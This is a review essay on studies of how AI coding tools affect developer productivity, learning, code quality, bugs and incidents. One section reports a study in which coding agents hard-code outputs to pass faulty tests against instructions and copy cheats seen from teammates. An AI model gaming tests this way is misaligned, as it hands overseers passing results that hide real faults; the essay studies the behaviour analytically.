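The best-known trial of AI coding tools measured time and did not count defects. In early 2025, the research organisation METR recruited 16 experienced developers to work on open-source projects they had known for five years on average, and randomly allowed or forbade AI on each of 246 tasks. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports that tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Afterwards, the developers estimated that AI had made them 20% faster.

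METR (2026) no longer found a slowdown when it repeated the experiment with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, starting in August 2025. Developers who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits 4% less, but both confidence intervals include zero (from 38% less time to 9% more, and from 15% less to 9% more). METR considers the data unreliable and thinks the true gain is probably larger. Many developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Of those who did take part, 30–50% held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and one finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without it.

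The gain varied between tasks and people. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and put the gain at 6% overall, 12% on tasks where the developer had expected AI to help a lot, and 25% for the developer who benefited most. Some participants told METR that the quality of their work, including how many tests they wrote, differed with and without AI, but the trial did not measure quality or how many of the changes were wrong. A future trial of error rates will face the same reluctance to work without AI, and the contributors who rely on AI most may be the least willing to give it up for half their work.

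The misjudgement in the first trial still matters because developers are supposed to be the first check on their own code. Experienced developers were wrong about whether they had saved time, and security is harder to judge. After the Gmail task in the trial by Mousavi and colleagues, only five of the 22 unaided developers recognised that their solution was insecure, as did two of the 22 who had used Copilot. The difference is too small to attribute to Copilot, but most of these developers would have sent their code for review believing that it was safe.

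### What people learn while using AI

Most weak engineers make fewer errors as they improve. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether AI help hinders that improvement. They gave 52 developers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. None of the developers had used Trio before. Half could use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on reading code, finding bugs and understanding the library's concepts.

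The AI group scored 17% lower, a moderate to large difference that would be unlikely to arise by chance. It was also not significantly faster, partly because some people spent more than 30% of their time writing questions to the assistant. The Decoder reports that the AI group ran into fewer errors of every kind during the tasks, while the others apparently learned from fixing theirs.

The assistant may therefore have lowered p on the day and raised it for later. A developer who understands less of the library will catch fewer of the assistant's mistakes in it and make more mistakes when working without help. The trial did not measure these later effects. The quiz came straight after the tasks, and nobody knows whether the gap would close after a month of using Trio at work.

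More than half of the participants had been coding for at least seven years, although InfoQ (2026) describes them as mostly junior. They were new to the library, and the result applies to anyone who picks up an unfamiliar tool, including senior engineers.

Scores varied widely with how people used the assistant. Those who handed over the coding finished in 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39%. Those who asked only conceptual questions took 22 minutes and scored 65%, and a few who had the assistant write the code and then asked it about the result took 24 minutes and scored 86%. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so the high scorers may simply have been more curious. If these habits do cause the difference, the same tool would help careful beginners improve but not hasty ones.

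### Code that another developer inherits

Zechner fears that agents fill a program with small faults until nobody can change it safely. Borg and colleagues tested the first step of that process, when a second person has to extend the first person's code. In the first phase, 76 participants added a feature to a recipe website, about half of them using late-2024 AI assistants, mainly Copilot, ChatGPT and Cursor. In the second phase, 75 new participants each extended a randomly assigned solution from the first phase without AI. Nearly all the participants were professionals.

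The new developers took a median of 136 minutes on code written with AI and 173 minutes on code written without it. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 90 minutes faster with AI to 38 minutes slower, so the result does not establish an advantage for AI. An automated score for how easy code is to understand, on a scale from 1 to 10, averaged 8.49 with AI and 8.44 without it, and tests covered about 70% of the code in both groups.

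The researchers wanted 128 people in the second phase but had 75, which gave them a little better than an even chance of detecting a medium-sized effect and about one chance in six of detecting a small one. Nearly half of all participants took breaks, so many of the times are their own estimates. The trial makes it unlikely that AI-assisted code of that period was dramatically harder to extend, but it could easily have been somewhat harder or easier.

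The experiment does not measure p directly, because Borg and colleagues discarded every solution that failed the acceptance tests, so the worst contributors' work never reached a second developer. It also covered only one handover, whereas Zechner worries about months of unread changes. One participant in the first phase added 10,788 lines for a feature that took the median AI user 123. That code scored well on the automated measure, but someone would still have to maintain it.

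### Cheating that spreads between agents

In all these trials, one person's mistakes don't spread to others. Agents in an organisation read each other's code, so bad practice can also spread that way. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether agents pick up cheating from one another, in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Vaid preregistered each experiment, fixing the predictions and analysis in writing before it began.

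Every agent received a programming problem with one faulty test. For example, the test might expect an addition program to return 5 when given 2 and 2. An honest agent would write correct code and fail the test, or report that the test is wrong, while a cheating agent would add a line that returns 5 only when given 2 and 2. The instructions always forbade this kind of cheating. Researchers call it reward hacking, which means earning a pass by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

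Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents into teams with a shared file that showed each teammate's last submission and whether the system had accepted it. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Cheating also rose among lone agents, though less, when the instructions merely stated the rule that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests; 30 of 68 cheated.

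Many agents cheated even when the cheat in the file had been rejected. When a note in the file said that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat's author, 68% of agents still copied it, down from 96%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat (34%) also cheated. This result is harder to interpret than the audit result, because between 6% and 44% of this model's agents cheated with an empty file, depending on the instructions. A likely reason for the copying is that a rejected cheat still shows agents how to pass the faulty test, which no honest solution can pass.

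Warnings worked better before the system had accepted a cheat. When an honest agent named the faulty test and the rule in the team's chat, 20% of agents cheated if the file carried no verdict on the cheat, but 82% did if the system had already accepted it. The habit weakened when a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty file. After the handover, the figures were 39% and 32%.

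Results differed greatly between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where an accepted cheat was in view. Vaid cautions that the ranking may depend on the setting, because another team found that an older Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. For *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*, Mawer (2026) planted an approved test hack in a code repository, a setting closer to ordinary work, and ran Claude Code there 200 times. No run removed the hack, and none copied it, which puts the copying rate below about 1.5% for that set-up. This was one blogger's informal test, and Vaid's only Anthropic model also refused to cheat, so we can't tell whether the repository or the model explains the result.

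An error-prone engineer may get a shortcut merged that colleagues' agents then treat as the local custom, which would raise p for other people too. Vaid's percentages overstate this effect because they apply only where an honest solution cannot pass the test. If one task in a hundred had such a test, a jump from 4% to 94% would add 0.9 percentage points to p. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and nobody has measured how often real projects contain one. However, the added errors would be hard to catch, because each would already have passed the test that should have caught it.

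## Studies of public code repositories

Most of the controlled trials ended before anyone had to maintain the code, but public repositories keep a much longer record. GitHub, the largest host of open-source software, stores every accepted change to a project, along with its author's name and any later changes that edited or removed it. Researchers can use this record to work out whether code written with AI needed more repairs in the months after it was merged. Researchers can't decide who uses AI, though, and projects that adopt it may differ from the rest in ways that also affect the number of errors.

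### Difference-in-differences

Several studies deal with this problem through difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change over time in a group that adopted something with the change in a similar group that did not. Suppose an automated code checker finds 1,000 warnings in a project just before it adopts a coding agent and 1,300 six months later. The agent may not be to blame for all 300 new warnings, because programs tend to collect warnings as they grow. In a similar project without an agent, the count rises from 800 to 900 over the same six months. The method attributes only the difference between the two increases to the agent:

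(1,300 − 1,000) − (900 − 800) = 200 warnings.

The projects can start from different levels, because the method measures each one against its own past. The method cancels out lasting differences between them, such as a stricter lead developer, and events that affect both alike, such as a new version of the code checker. It doesn't cancel out anything else that changes in one project when it adopts an agent. If a team brings in an agent because it is about to rewrite half of its program, the estimate of the agent's effect will include the effects of the rewrite.

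The result therefore depends on the assumption that both groups would have followed parallel trends if neither had adopted an agent. Nobody can check this directly, so researchers compare them in the months before adoption. If the groups were already diverging then, the estimate is suspect.

### Copilot's 2021 preview and the core developers

The earliest evidence comes from code-completion tools. In June 2021 GitHub released a preview of Copilot that officially supported five programming languages, including Python and JavaScript. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, Medappa et al., 2025) compared 1,660 open-source projects written mainly in those languages with 1,095 written in others, such as Java and C++, over the year before the release and the year after. The researchers chose only Microsoft-owned projects because the company's staff probably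 had early access to Copilot, but could not see who used it.

In the supported languages, the number of lines added rose by 17.7% and pull requests by 4.3%, relative to the other projects. For a given number of pull requests, developers added 2.4% more follow-up commits (saved batches of changes) after first submitting their work. Xu and colleagues treat this rework as a measure of technical debt. But developers did it before the code was merged, so it mainly suggests that first drafts got slightly worse and that reviewers noticed.

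The distribution of work among contributors changed more than the total amount. Xu and colleagues sorted 1,699 contributors into four groups by how many commits they had made before the preview. Commits rose by 43.5% in the least active quarter and about 12% in the next, hardly changed in the third, and fell by 19% in the most active quarter, the "core" developers. Core developers also reviewed 6.5% more pull requests, spread over about 5% more projects.

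The people who knew the projects least were submitting more code, while those who knew them best were writing less and reviewing more, as anyone worried about AI multiplying bad decisions would expect. However, the evidence for extra reviews is weak. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% fewer reviews to 14% more, so there may have been no increase. Extra reviewing also explains at most a small part of the drop in commits. The researchers estimate that a core developer reviewed about ten more pull requests a year and made 164 fewer commits, and ten reviews can hardly take as long as 164 commits.

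Some of the drop may not have been due to Copilot. People who are unusually busy one year tend to be less busy the next, and unusually quiet people tend to get busier. Comparing them with equally busy people working in the other languages would cancel this out. Xu and colleagues write that they estimated the effect separately for each group, but their equations don't show whether they divided the comparison developers the same way.

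The least active contributors were not necessarily error-prone, either. A Microsoft engineer with 20 years' experience who rarely touched a particular project would have been in the least active quarter. The study still comes closer than the rest of this research to measuring whose output AI increases, but it covers a code-completion tool, not an agent.

### AI editors and autonomous agents

Hao He and colleagues later studied 807 open-source projects that adopted the AI code editor Cursor. Output rose only for a while. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that warnings from a code checker rose by 30% and complexity by 41%, that both increases lasted, and that the worse code then slowed the projects down. Zechner's argument about compounding errors predicts this sequence.

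*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) covers agents that submit whole pull requests. The researchers dated each project's adoption from the first month in which an agent submitted one. Most projects adopted agents in the spring or summer of 2025. The researchers matched them with projects that had the same main language and a similar history of activity, and separated projects that already used an AI editor from those where the agent was the first visible AI tool.

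The researchers measured quality with SonarQube, a program that reads code without running it. It gives warnings about suspicious patterns and calculates "cognitive complexity", a score for how hard the code is to follow. Nested loops and conditions raise the score.

| Projects that adopted agents | Commits | Lines added | Warnings | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent was the first AI tool (401) | +36% | +77% | +18% | +35% |
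| Already used an AI editor (117) | +3%* | −6%* | +19%* | +43% |

\* Too uncertain to distinguish from no change.

Agarwal and colleagues estimate that warnings rose by about 18% and complexity by 39%. They adjusted for program size, so the agents' greater output alone shouldn't explain the increases.

The results were worse for projects that already used an AI editor, because their code grew more complex without a lasting increase in output. This half of the study is also less reliable. It had only 73 comparison projects, and the adopters' code was already significantly more complex two months before they adopted an agent, so the agent can't have caused that difference. Agarwal and colleagues call such early differences "concerning", though they don't think there were enough of them to show that the groups had been diverging for long.

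In the other group, commits more than doubled in the month of adoption and then fell back to a smaller increase. Part of that peak comes from how the adoption month was defined, since a month counted only if an agent submitted something in it. The later increase is more informative, and it is large enough to matter for the harm formula. If a project makes 36% more changes, the share that end in an escaped error must fall by about a quarter to keep the number of escaped errors the same.

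### Written instructions for agents

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues suspected that these averages hid large differences between teams. Some teams keep files in the repository that tell an agent how to behave there. A file might forbid unexplained numbers in the code, or require the agent to run a code checker before it reports that it has finished. The researchers found 509 of the 518 adopters that Agarwal and colleagues had studied, and looked for such files in their repositories. A little over half had at least one.

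Among projects where the agent was the first AI tool, complexity rose by 53% in those without configuration files and by 27% in those with them. In the same order, warnings rose by 24% and 14%, and commits by 38% and 28%. Duplicated code rose by about 15% in both groups, which is surprising if the files work by making agents follow a project's conventions.

There is only thin evidence that a few pages of text halved the damage. Based on the published standard errors, and treating the two groups as independent, the gap in complexity is roughly 1.3 times its own standard error. Researchers usually look for a gap of about twice the standard error. The increase within each group is statistically significant, but the difference between the two increases could be due to chance.

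A bigger problem is that Denisov-Blanch and colleagues classified each project by the files it had in November 2025, at the end of the study. Among the projects in this comparison that had files by then, only 3.8% had committed the first one before the month they adopted an agent. Some of the others may have written their instructions because the agent was making a mess, in which case the comparison would understate the files' benefit. Others may have been well-run projects that would have kept their code tidy anyway. Projects with files were also more popular, with an average of 4,907 stars (roughly GitHub's version of a bookmark) against 831 for those without.

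Nobody assessed what the files contained, so an empty template counted as much as a carefully maintained set of rules. In a separate sample of 441 private repositories from 27 companies, Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that teams never changed 74% of such files after first committing them. They rightly describe their result as a hypothesis for others to test. Writing the instructions takes very little effort, so a team might reasonably try it without waiting for better evidence.

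### What a warning is worth

All the results on agents so far depend on SonarQube's warnings and complexity scores. In *Beyond Bug Fixes*, Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026) give a good idea of what such warnings contain. They ran SonarQube on the code before and after each of 1,210 merged pull requests in which agents had tried to fix bugs in Python projects.

About 16% of the pull requests introduced at least one new problem. Of the 1,190 problems, 89% were "code smells", which make code harder to maintain but don't stop it working. The most common, with 212 cases, was repeating the same text in several places instead of storing it once, which few users would probably notice. Only 48 of the problems were bugs, although SonarQube put most of those in its most severe category. Nearly half of the bugs were calls that passed a function the wrong number of arguments, which can crash a Python program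 when it reaches that line.

Cursor's 40 pull requests introduced 331 problems, 233 of them in a single pull request, while 100 pull requests from the agent Devin introduced 99. When Cynthia and colleagues divided the number of problems by the number of lines changed, the differences between agents were no longer statistically significant, though Cursor's typical rate was still somewhat high. Larger changes brought more warnings, whichever agent wrote them.

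The study had no human comparison group, so we can't tell from it whether people would have introduced fewer problems per line. It does show how an agent can leave a project with many more warnings just by writing more code. If the agent writes 77% more lines at the old rate of warnings per line, it adds 77% more warnings.

Warnings also miss the most serious mistakes. SonarQube checks how code is written, so it might give no warning about the online shop's nightly program, even though the program deletes baskets that the refunds department needs. An 18% rise in warnings suggests that future changes will be slower and riskier, but it can't be converted into a number of outages or lost records.

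### Which lines need repair

Later bug fixes are a more direct sign of real harm, because somebody had to find each fault first. In *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, Xia and Miller (2026) followed lines of code in 182 open-source projects between May 2025 and May 2026. For every new line, they recorded whether an agent or a person had written it, whether a later commit changed or deleted it, and what that commit was for. They attributed a line to an agent if the agent's name appeared in the commit's author details or signature.

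Overall, agents' lines were not significantly more likely to need changing than people's. The estimated rate was 11% higher, with a confidence interval from 15% lower to 45% higher. Results varied so much between projects that the average is a poor guide to any one of them.

The reasons for the changes did differ. Agents' lines underwent corrective maintenance (bug fixes, security fixes and reverts) at a 46% higher rate. The confidence interval runs from 2% to 108%, so the true rate could be barely higher or about double. Bug fixes accounted for nearly all of the difference. The estimates for security fixes and reverts were also higher for agents, but too uncertain to count as evidence. By contrast, commits that only tidied up formatting touched agents' lines about half as often.

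The gap is modest in absolute terms. Within 180 days of the merge, bug fixes had changed about 4.0% of the lines written by agents and 2.7% of those written by people, a difference of 13 lines per thousand. This would be a nuisance for a team that writes as much code as before. But if a team doubled its output and had the agent write all of it, the number of lines needing a bug fix would roughly triple, from 27 to 80 for every thousand lines the team used to write.

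A bug fix doesn't prove that every line it touched was faulty, because programmers often rearrange sound code when they repair the code beside it. Xia and Miller also classified commits largely by their descriptions and the types of file they changed. One of the researchers labelled 100 commits by hand, and those labels agreed very closely with the automatic ones. But agents made nearly half of the bug fixes to agents' lines. If agents are more likely than people to describe a small adjustment as a "fix", the 46% will be too high. People made the rest of those fixes, so agents' code did create repair work for them.

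Xia and Miller also ran two automated security checkers on each commit. For the same amount of code, agents introduced 14% more security warnings than people, and 51% more of the most severe kind. Agents also added slightly more outside components with known vulnerabilities. These estimates are much more precise than the one for bug fixes, with an interval of 33% to 70% for the most severe warnings. However, nobody checked how many of the warnings pointed to flaws an attacker could have exploited.

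Repair work may also build up as agents write more of a project. When the agent-written share of a project's code was ten percentage points higher at the end of one month, the odds that a commit in the next month was corrective were about 8% higher. In a project where 20% of commits are corrective, that would mean a rise to a little over 21%. The increase was about the same for commits made by people. As Xia and Miller describe it, the model adjusts for how many commits a project makes but not for the passage of time. The result would look much the same if projects needed more repairs as the year went on while agents happened to be writing more of the code.

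### AI use without a label

The people in the comparison group were almost certainly using AI too. A developer who pastes an answer from a chatbot, or accepts a suggestion from a code editor, usually commits the result under their own name. Xia and Miller could not detect this, and they expect it to make the two groups look more alike than they are.

Suppose a quarter of the lines counted as human came from AI, and 4.0% of those needed bug fixes, the same rate as for lines labelled as AI. For the whole group to average the observed 2.7%, only about 2.3% of the lines people wrote would need fixes. The gap between AI and people would then be 1.7 percentage points instead of 1.3.

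But unlabelled AI code may differ from labelled code. People who accept an agent's work as it stands will probably leave the agent's signature on it, while those who rewrite half of it may commit it as their own. The labelled lines would then be the least supervised, and the 46% would overstate the problem with AI-written code in general. It might still be about right for the contributors this debate is about, who submit whatever the agent produces.

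### A comparison that found no extra bugs

Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, studied the histories of several hundred Python projects and reached a different conclusion. They compared 2,275 merged pull requests from agents with 2,275 from people, taken from the same projects and periods. They then divided each project's use of agents into four equal periods. In all four, a smaller share of the agents' pull requests than of people's later turned out to have introduced a bug. The difference was statistically significant only in the last period, where it was tiny.

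To decide which pull requests had introduced bugs, the researchers searched for later commits with words such as "fix" or "crash" in their descriptions. An algorithm called SZZ then traced the repaired lines back to the commit that had last changed them. In an earlier evaluation, the version of SZZ they used found 67% of the commits known to have introduced bugs, but only 39% of the commits it flagged had actually introduced one.

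This many false alarms can hide a real difference. Suppose that four in ten flags on people's work are correct, that agents introduce 50% more bugs, and that false alarms are equally common for both. Agents' pull requests would then get twelve flags for every ten on people's, so a 50% difference would look like 20%. But equally common false alarms would not explain why agents looked better than people in all four periods.

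The choice of tasks might explain the difference. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found that agents worked most often on documentation, testing and updates to the outside components that a project uses. Changes to documentation are unlikely to introduce bugs. They matched pull requests by project and period but not by task, whereas Xia and Miller adjusted for whether each file held program code, tests, documentation or something else. If people give agents the easier work, a comparison that ignores the task will make the agents look better than they are.

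The pull requests had also been screened before they were merged. Projects merged about 77% of agents' pull requests in the full dataset and around 85% of people's. Reviewers may have rejected more of the agents' bad work, leaving merged changes that were about as safe as people's. In the harm formula, p could have been higher for agents than for people while p × (1 − d), the share of changes that end in an escaped error, was the same for both. Xia and Miller tracked commits instead of pull requests, so their sample could include code that agents' users added directly, without approval. That may be another reason they found more repairs.

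Xia and Miller's measure is on balance the better one, because it follows each line and accounts for file type. But the lower end of their interval is only a 2% difference. Together, the two studies are consistent with agents' merged code being about as reliable as people's, and they don't support a claim that it is several times worse.

Xia and Miller also included only projects with pull requests from agents in at least three different months and regular commits over the past six months. This would exclude teams that tried an agent, regretted it and stopped after a few weeks, as well as projects that everybody had left because the code was so tangled. Zechner's worst cases would therefore be missing from their data. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues required only one or two pull requests from an agent, so their comparison could include teams that tried an agent and stopped, though each would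 have contributed very few pull requests. Both studies omit projects that never allowed AI contributions, and the maintainers of those projects may have had good reasons for refusing them.

The studies are also not fully independent, because four of them draw on the same source. Agarwal and colleagues, Mazloomzadeh and colleagues, and Cynthia and colleagues all used AIDev, a public collection of agents' pull requests, and Denisov-Blanch and colleagues reused the data of Agarwal and colleagues. Any kind of agent use missing from AIDev would therefore be missing from all four studies.

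### Who checks the agents' work

*Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues, 2026) shows why the share of pull requests that projects accept is a poor measure of agents. The study used a model to predict whether a project would merge a pull request from 64 of its characteristics. The sample contained 33,596 pull requests from agents and 6,618 from people. Facts about the submitter, such as their number of followers and earlier reviews, accounted for 76% of the model's explanatory power for agents and 69% for people. The size of the change and the details of its commits accounted for about 4% in both cases.

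Whether the same account submitted and merged the pull request mattered far more than any other fact about the submitter. The same account did both for 77.5% of the agents' merged pull requests and 57.6% of people's. Some agents, including OpenAI's Codex, submit pull requests under the account of the person who ran them. So in many of these cases, a developer with permission to merge asked an agent for a change and accepted it alone. People with that permission usually merge what they asked for, so a high acceptance rate may be weak evidence of the code's quality.

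Someone else may have read the change first. To look for signs of this, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues read 364 merged pull requests from agents for *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026). All were in popular projects and had at least one comment from a person. In 79%, they found no sign that a reviewer had asked for a revision or made one. In another 15%, the agent revised its work after feedback or a reviewer corrected the code directly. The remaining cases were unclear.

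The 79% does not measure negligence, because a good change that a reviewer read carefully can leave the same record as a bad one that nobody read. Rejections are just as hard to interpret. Of 353 rejected pull requests, Peralta and colleagues could attribute only 36% to a clear failure by the agent. Another 31% were rejected for reasons such as duplicating someone else's work, and a third had no visible reason.

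Xia and Miller found a link between missing review and later work on the code. For 177 of their projects, they calculated how much more often agents' lines changed than people's lines, a ratio they called the agentic maintenance burden. They tested whether six characteristics of a project could predict this burden. The strongest statistical evidence was for the share of merged pull requests that nobody had reviewed. Each increase of ten percentage points in that share was associated with a burden about 6% higher.

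Converted to the same ten-point step, the confidence interval runs from 0.1% to about 12%, so it only just excludes zero. The six characteristics together explained 6% of the variation between projects. Xia and Miller picked those six after exploring the data, which makes a chance pattern more likely to look significant.

They suggest that weaker safeguards in general go with a higher burden, and mention technical debt and poor testing as further signs of this. Neither result was statistically significant, and the one for tests seems to be in the opposite direction. A project where test files made up ten percentage points more of the changed files had a burden about 7% higher, with an interval from 2% lower to 16% higher. The study therefore does not support the idea that projects with more testing had less trouble with agents' code, though counting changed test files is a poor way to judge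 how good the tests are.

The burden includes every later change to a line, whether a repair, a new feature or cleanup. A lone developer who merges everything unread and has the agent rewrite its own code each week to try out new ideas would therefore have a high burden even if the code never failed, though projects that skip review may well let more bugs through.

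## Company delivery data and developer surveys

Public repositories show which lines of code later needed repair, but usually not whether a fault caused an outage. Companies have this information in their release logs and incident records, which they seldom publish. Outsiders rely mostly on surveys of people who work in software and on pooled customer data from firms that sell tools to engineering departments.

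### What DORA measured

The best-known survey is DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025). DORA, originally short for DevOps Research and Assessment, is a research programme Google Cloud has owned since 2018. Nearly 5,000 technology professionals answered the survey in June and July 2025.

DORA used the answers to score software delivery on throughput and instability. Throughput combines how often a team releases, how long a finished change takes to reach users, and how quickly the team recovers from a failed release. Instability combines the change failure rate with the "rework rate", the share of releases that were unplanned and made because of a problem in production.

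DORA counted recovery time towards stability until 2024, when it moved the measure to throughput. RedMonk's *DORA 2025* (2025), a commentary by an analyst firm that has Google as a client, explains that DORA made the change because the change failure rate didn't vary in step with the other measures. As a result, a team that breaks its service often and repairs it within minutes can score as both fast and unstable, and neither score includes blast radius, meaning how many users or systems a failure affects.

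DORA measured AI adoption by asking people how much they had relied on AI at work in the past three months, how much they trusted its output, and how often they used it when they had a problem to solve. It then compared people who had similar personal traits, working environments and team processes. Those with higher adoption scores reported higher throughput, better code and better products, but also more instability.

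In 2024, DORA found that each 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with 1.5% lower throughput and 7.2% higher instability. In 2025, AI adoption was associated with higher throughput, but still with higher instability. The link with instability was modest. The scale on DORA's chart of the 2025 effects ends at 0.2 standard deviations, and an increase of that size would move an average team to about the 58th percentile for instability.

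Some engineers accept extra failures because AI also helps them fix failures quickly. DORA checked whether instability did less damage to products and caused less burnout among people who used AI more, and found no evidence that it did. This counts somewhat against the view that fixing failures quickly makes up for having more of them, although the same people reported their AI use, the instability and the damage.

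The survey can't establish that AI caused the instability. People who work on an unreliable service have more emergencies, and they may use AI to help handle them. The results are also weak evidence about coding agents, because 61% of respondents had never let AI work in the background without direct oversight. Most used it for chat or to complete lines of code.

In the same survey, 59% of respondents thought AI had improved code quality and 10% thought it had made it worse. The majority could be right even though instability rose, since a team can write slightly better changes but produce more of them than its testers can handle.

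### What the amplifier claim rests on

DORA summarises its findings by calling AI an amplifier that magnifies "the strengths of high-performing organizations and the dysfunctions of struggling ones". This claim is about organisations, whereas Zechner's similar worry is about careless engineers. How well a company is run does not determine how careful each of its engineers is.

To show that AI amplifies organisations' existing strengths and weaknesses, researchers need evidence that it affects strong and weak organisations differently, which the average link between AI and instability doesn't provide. DORA's main statistical evidence is that seven practices are associated with larger benefits from AI. *Announcing the 2025 DORA Report* (Harvey and DeBellis, 2025) gives two examples. AI had a more positive effect on the performance of teams that focused on users' needs, and organisations got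 more value from AI if they had a good internal platform (shared tools for building and releasing software).

Both examples support one half of the claim, that strong organisations gain more. Supporting the other half would require evidence that failures rise more at organisations with poor testing or slow feedback. Harvey and DeBellis say that more changes lead to instability where such controls are weak, but they present this as their "central theory". The theory is sensible, and in the harm formula it means that d falls when N rises.

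DORA also sorted respondents into seven team profiles. Two of them, which together contain 40% of respondents, combine high throughput with low instability, so teams can be both fast and reliable. Another 11% are in a "legacy bottleneck" group, whose unstable systems keep them busy with unplanned work. The profiles alone don't support the amplifier claim, though they are often mentioned alongside it. The researchers built them from eight scores, including throughput, instability and burnout, but not AI use.

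The report's foreword also describes a trial of AI tools at Adidas. Teams that could release their software independently and got quick feedback had productivity gains of 20% to 30%, while teams whose work was tied to the company's central business software gained little or nothing. Adidas measured commits, pull requests and how fast features were delivered, so the results cover output but not faults.

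### A forecast of temporary instability

DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) is a guide to estimating the financial return on AI, with a calculator whose assumptions each company is supposed to replace with its own figures. In the sample calculation, the change failure rate rises from 5% to 6% after a company adopts AI, and the extra downtime costs $344,000 (InfoQ, 2026). These numbers are illustrative, not measured, though people sometimes quote them as findings.

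For illustration, if the share of releases that fail rose from 5% to 6%, a company would have 20% more failures for the same number of releases. If AI also led it to release 25% more often, it would have 50% more failures.

DORA expects the problems to be temporary. It describes a "J-curve" in which productivity dips and systems become less stable while people learn the tools, check AI-written code and adapt their tests and approvals to the larger volume, after which the benefits grow. Nathen Harvey, who leads the programme, told TechTarget he was not surprised to see throughput improve before instability fell.

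The forecast is hard to test because DORA also says that nobody can predict how deep the dip will be or how long it will last. A company whose failures were still rising after two years could conclude that it was still in the dip. As of July 2026, DORA had no new survey to settle the question, and its website still listed the guide to returns as its latest report.

### Faros's records from 4,000 teams

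Faros sells software that collects data from a company's engineering tools, so it can count bugs and incidents without relying on people's opinions. Its *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) covers 22,000 developers in more than 4,000 teams over about two years. The report compares each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest use.

| Measure | Change from lowest to highest AI use |
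|---|---|
| Merged pull requests per developer | +16.2% |
| Lines changed per pull request | +51.3% |
| Median time in review | +441.5% |
| Pull requests merged without any review | +31.3% |
| Bugs per developer | +54% |
| Bugs per pull request | +28.7% |
| Monthly incidents | +57.9% |
| Incidents per pull request | +242.7% |

Many readers attribute some of these numbers to DORA. *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game*, for example, credits the 242% and "nearly 60 percent" increases in incidents to DORA's guide to returns. Both numbers match Faros's figures, and Faros dates its analysis to March 2026, a month after DORA retrieved most of the sources for its guide. The confusion may come from pages such as Faros's *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025*, which discusses both organisations' results together. That page also reports a 98% increase in merged pull requests, which is Faros's figure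 from 2025.

The comparison's main weakness is that it has no control group. AI use grew over the period, so a team's low-use quarters will mostly be its early ones. If a company gained customers over those two years, or got better at recording incidents, the resulting increase would look like an effect of AI. The studies of Cursor and coding agents on GitHub tried to remove such trends by comparing adopters with similar projects. Faros also published only the measures that correlated significantly with AI use, which makes its list look more dramatic than a full one would.

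Faros also has an interest in the result. It tells companies to measure their incidents more closely and put guardrails on their coding agents. According to Faros' *Frequently Asked Questions*, its product tracks what companies spend on AI and what they get for it, and enforces rules about how they use it. A report of large gains with large hidden problems is good advertising for such a product, though that doesn't make the numbers wrong.

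The large increase in review time is roughly what a busy queue would produce. In the invented team with one reviewer, adding a fifth more changes made each one take five times as long to clear. Faros took its figure from the status of tasks in tracking software, so it includes time when nobody was reading the change. Faros thinks the delay mainly reflects poor code that reviewers have to bring up to standard. That may be part of it, but larger pull requests and a fuller queue could explain much of the increase even if code quality stayed the same.

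It is also unclear how much review declined. If the 31.3% refers to the number of unreviewed pull requests, part of the increase comes from the 16.2% rise in pull requests overall. The unreviewed share would then have risen by about 13%, for example from 10% to 11.3%. At the software firm studied by He and colleagues, automated reviewers took over much of the review work. Faros counts a pull request as unreviewed only if neither a person nor an AI system reviewed it.

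About a tenth of the dataset includes release data. In that part, teams released roughly 11% less often when they used AI more, whereas DORA's respondents reported higher throughput. If teams merge more code but release less often, each release contains more changes, which makes a faulty change harder to find.

Faros openly disagrees with DORA on whether good engineering practice helps. It writes that organisations with strong practices before AI suffered the same decline in quality as the rest, and that surveys miss such problems because they record how developers feel. But Faros's findings don't include separate figures for strong and weak organisations, so readers can't tell how similar the declines were. DORA's survey also recorded the rise in instability in both 2024 and 2025. Faros and DORA may be describing different effects, since DORA's examples of amplification concern benefits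 and Faros is discussing harm.

### Incident figures that do not fit together

Faros's most quoted result is a 242.7% rise in incidents per pull request, which is very hard to reconcile with the other figures in the table.

If monthly incidents rise by 57.9% and merged pull requests by 16.2%, incidents per pull request should rise by

1.579 ÷ 1.162 − 1 = 36%.

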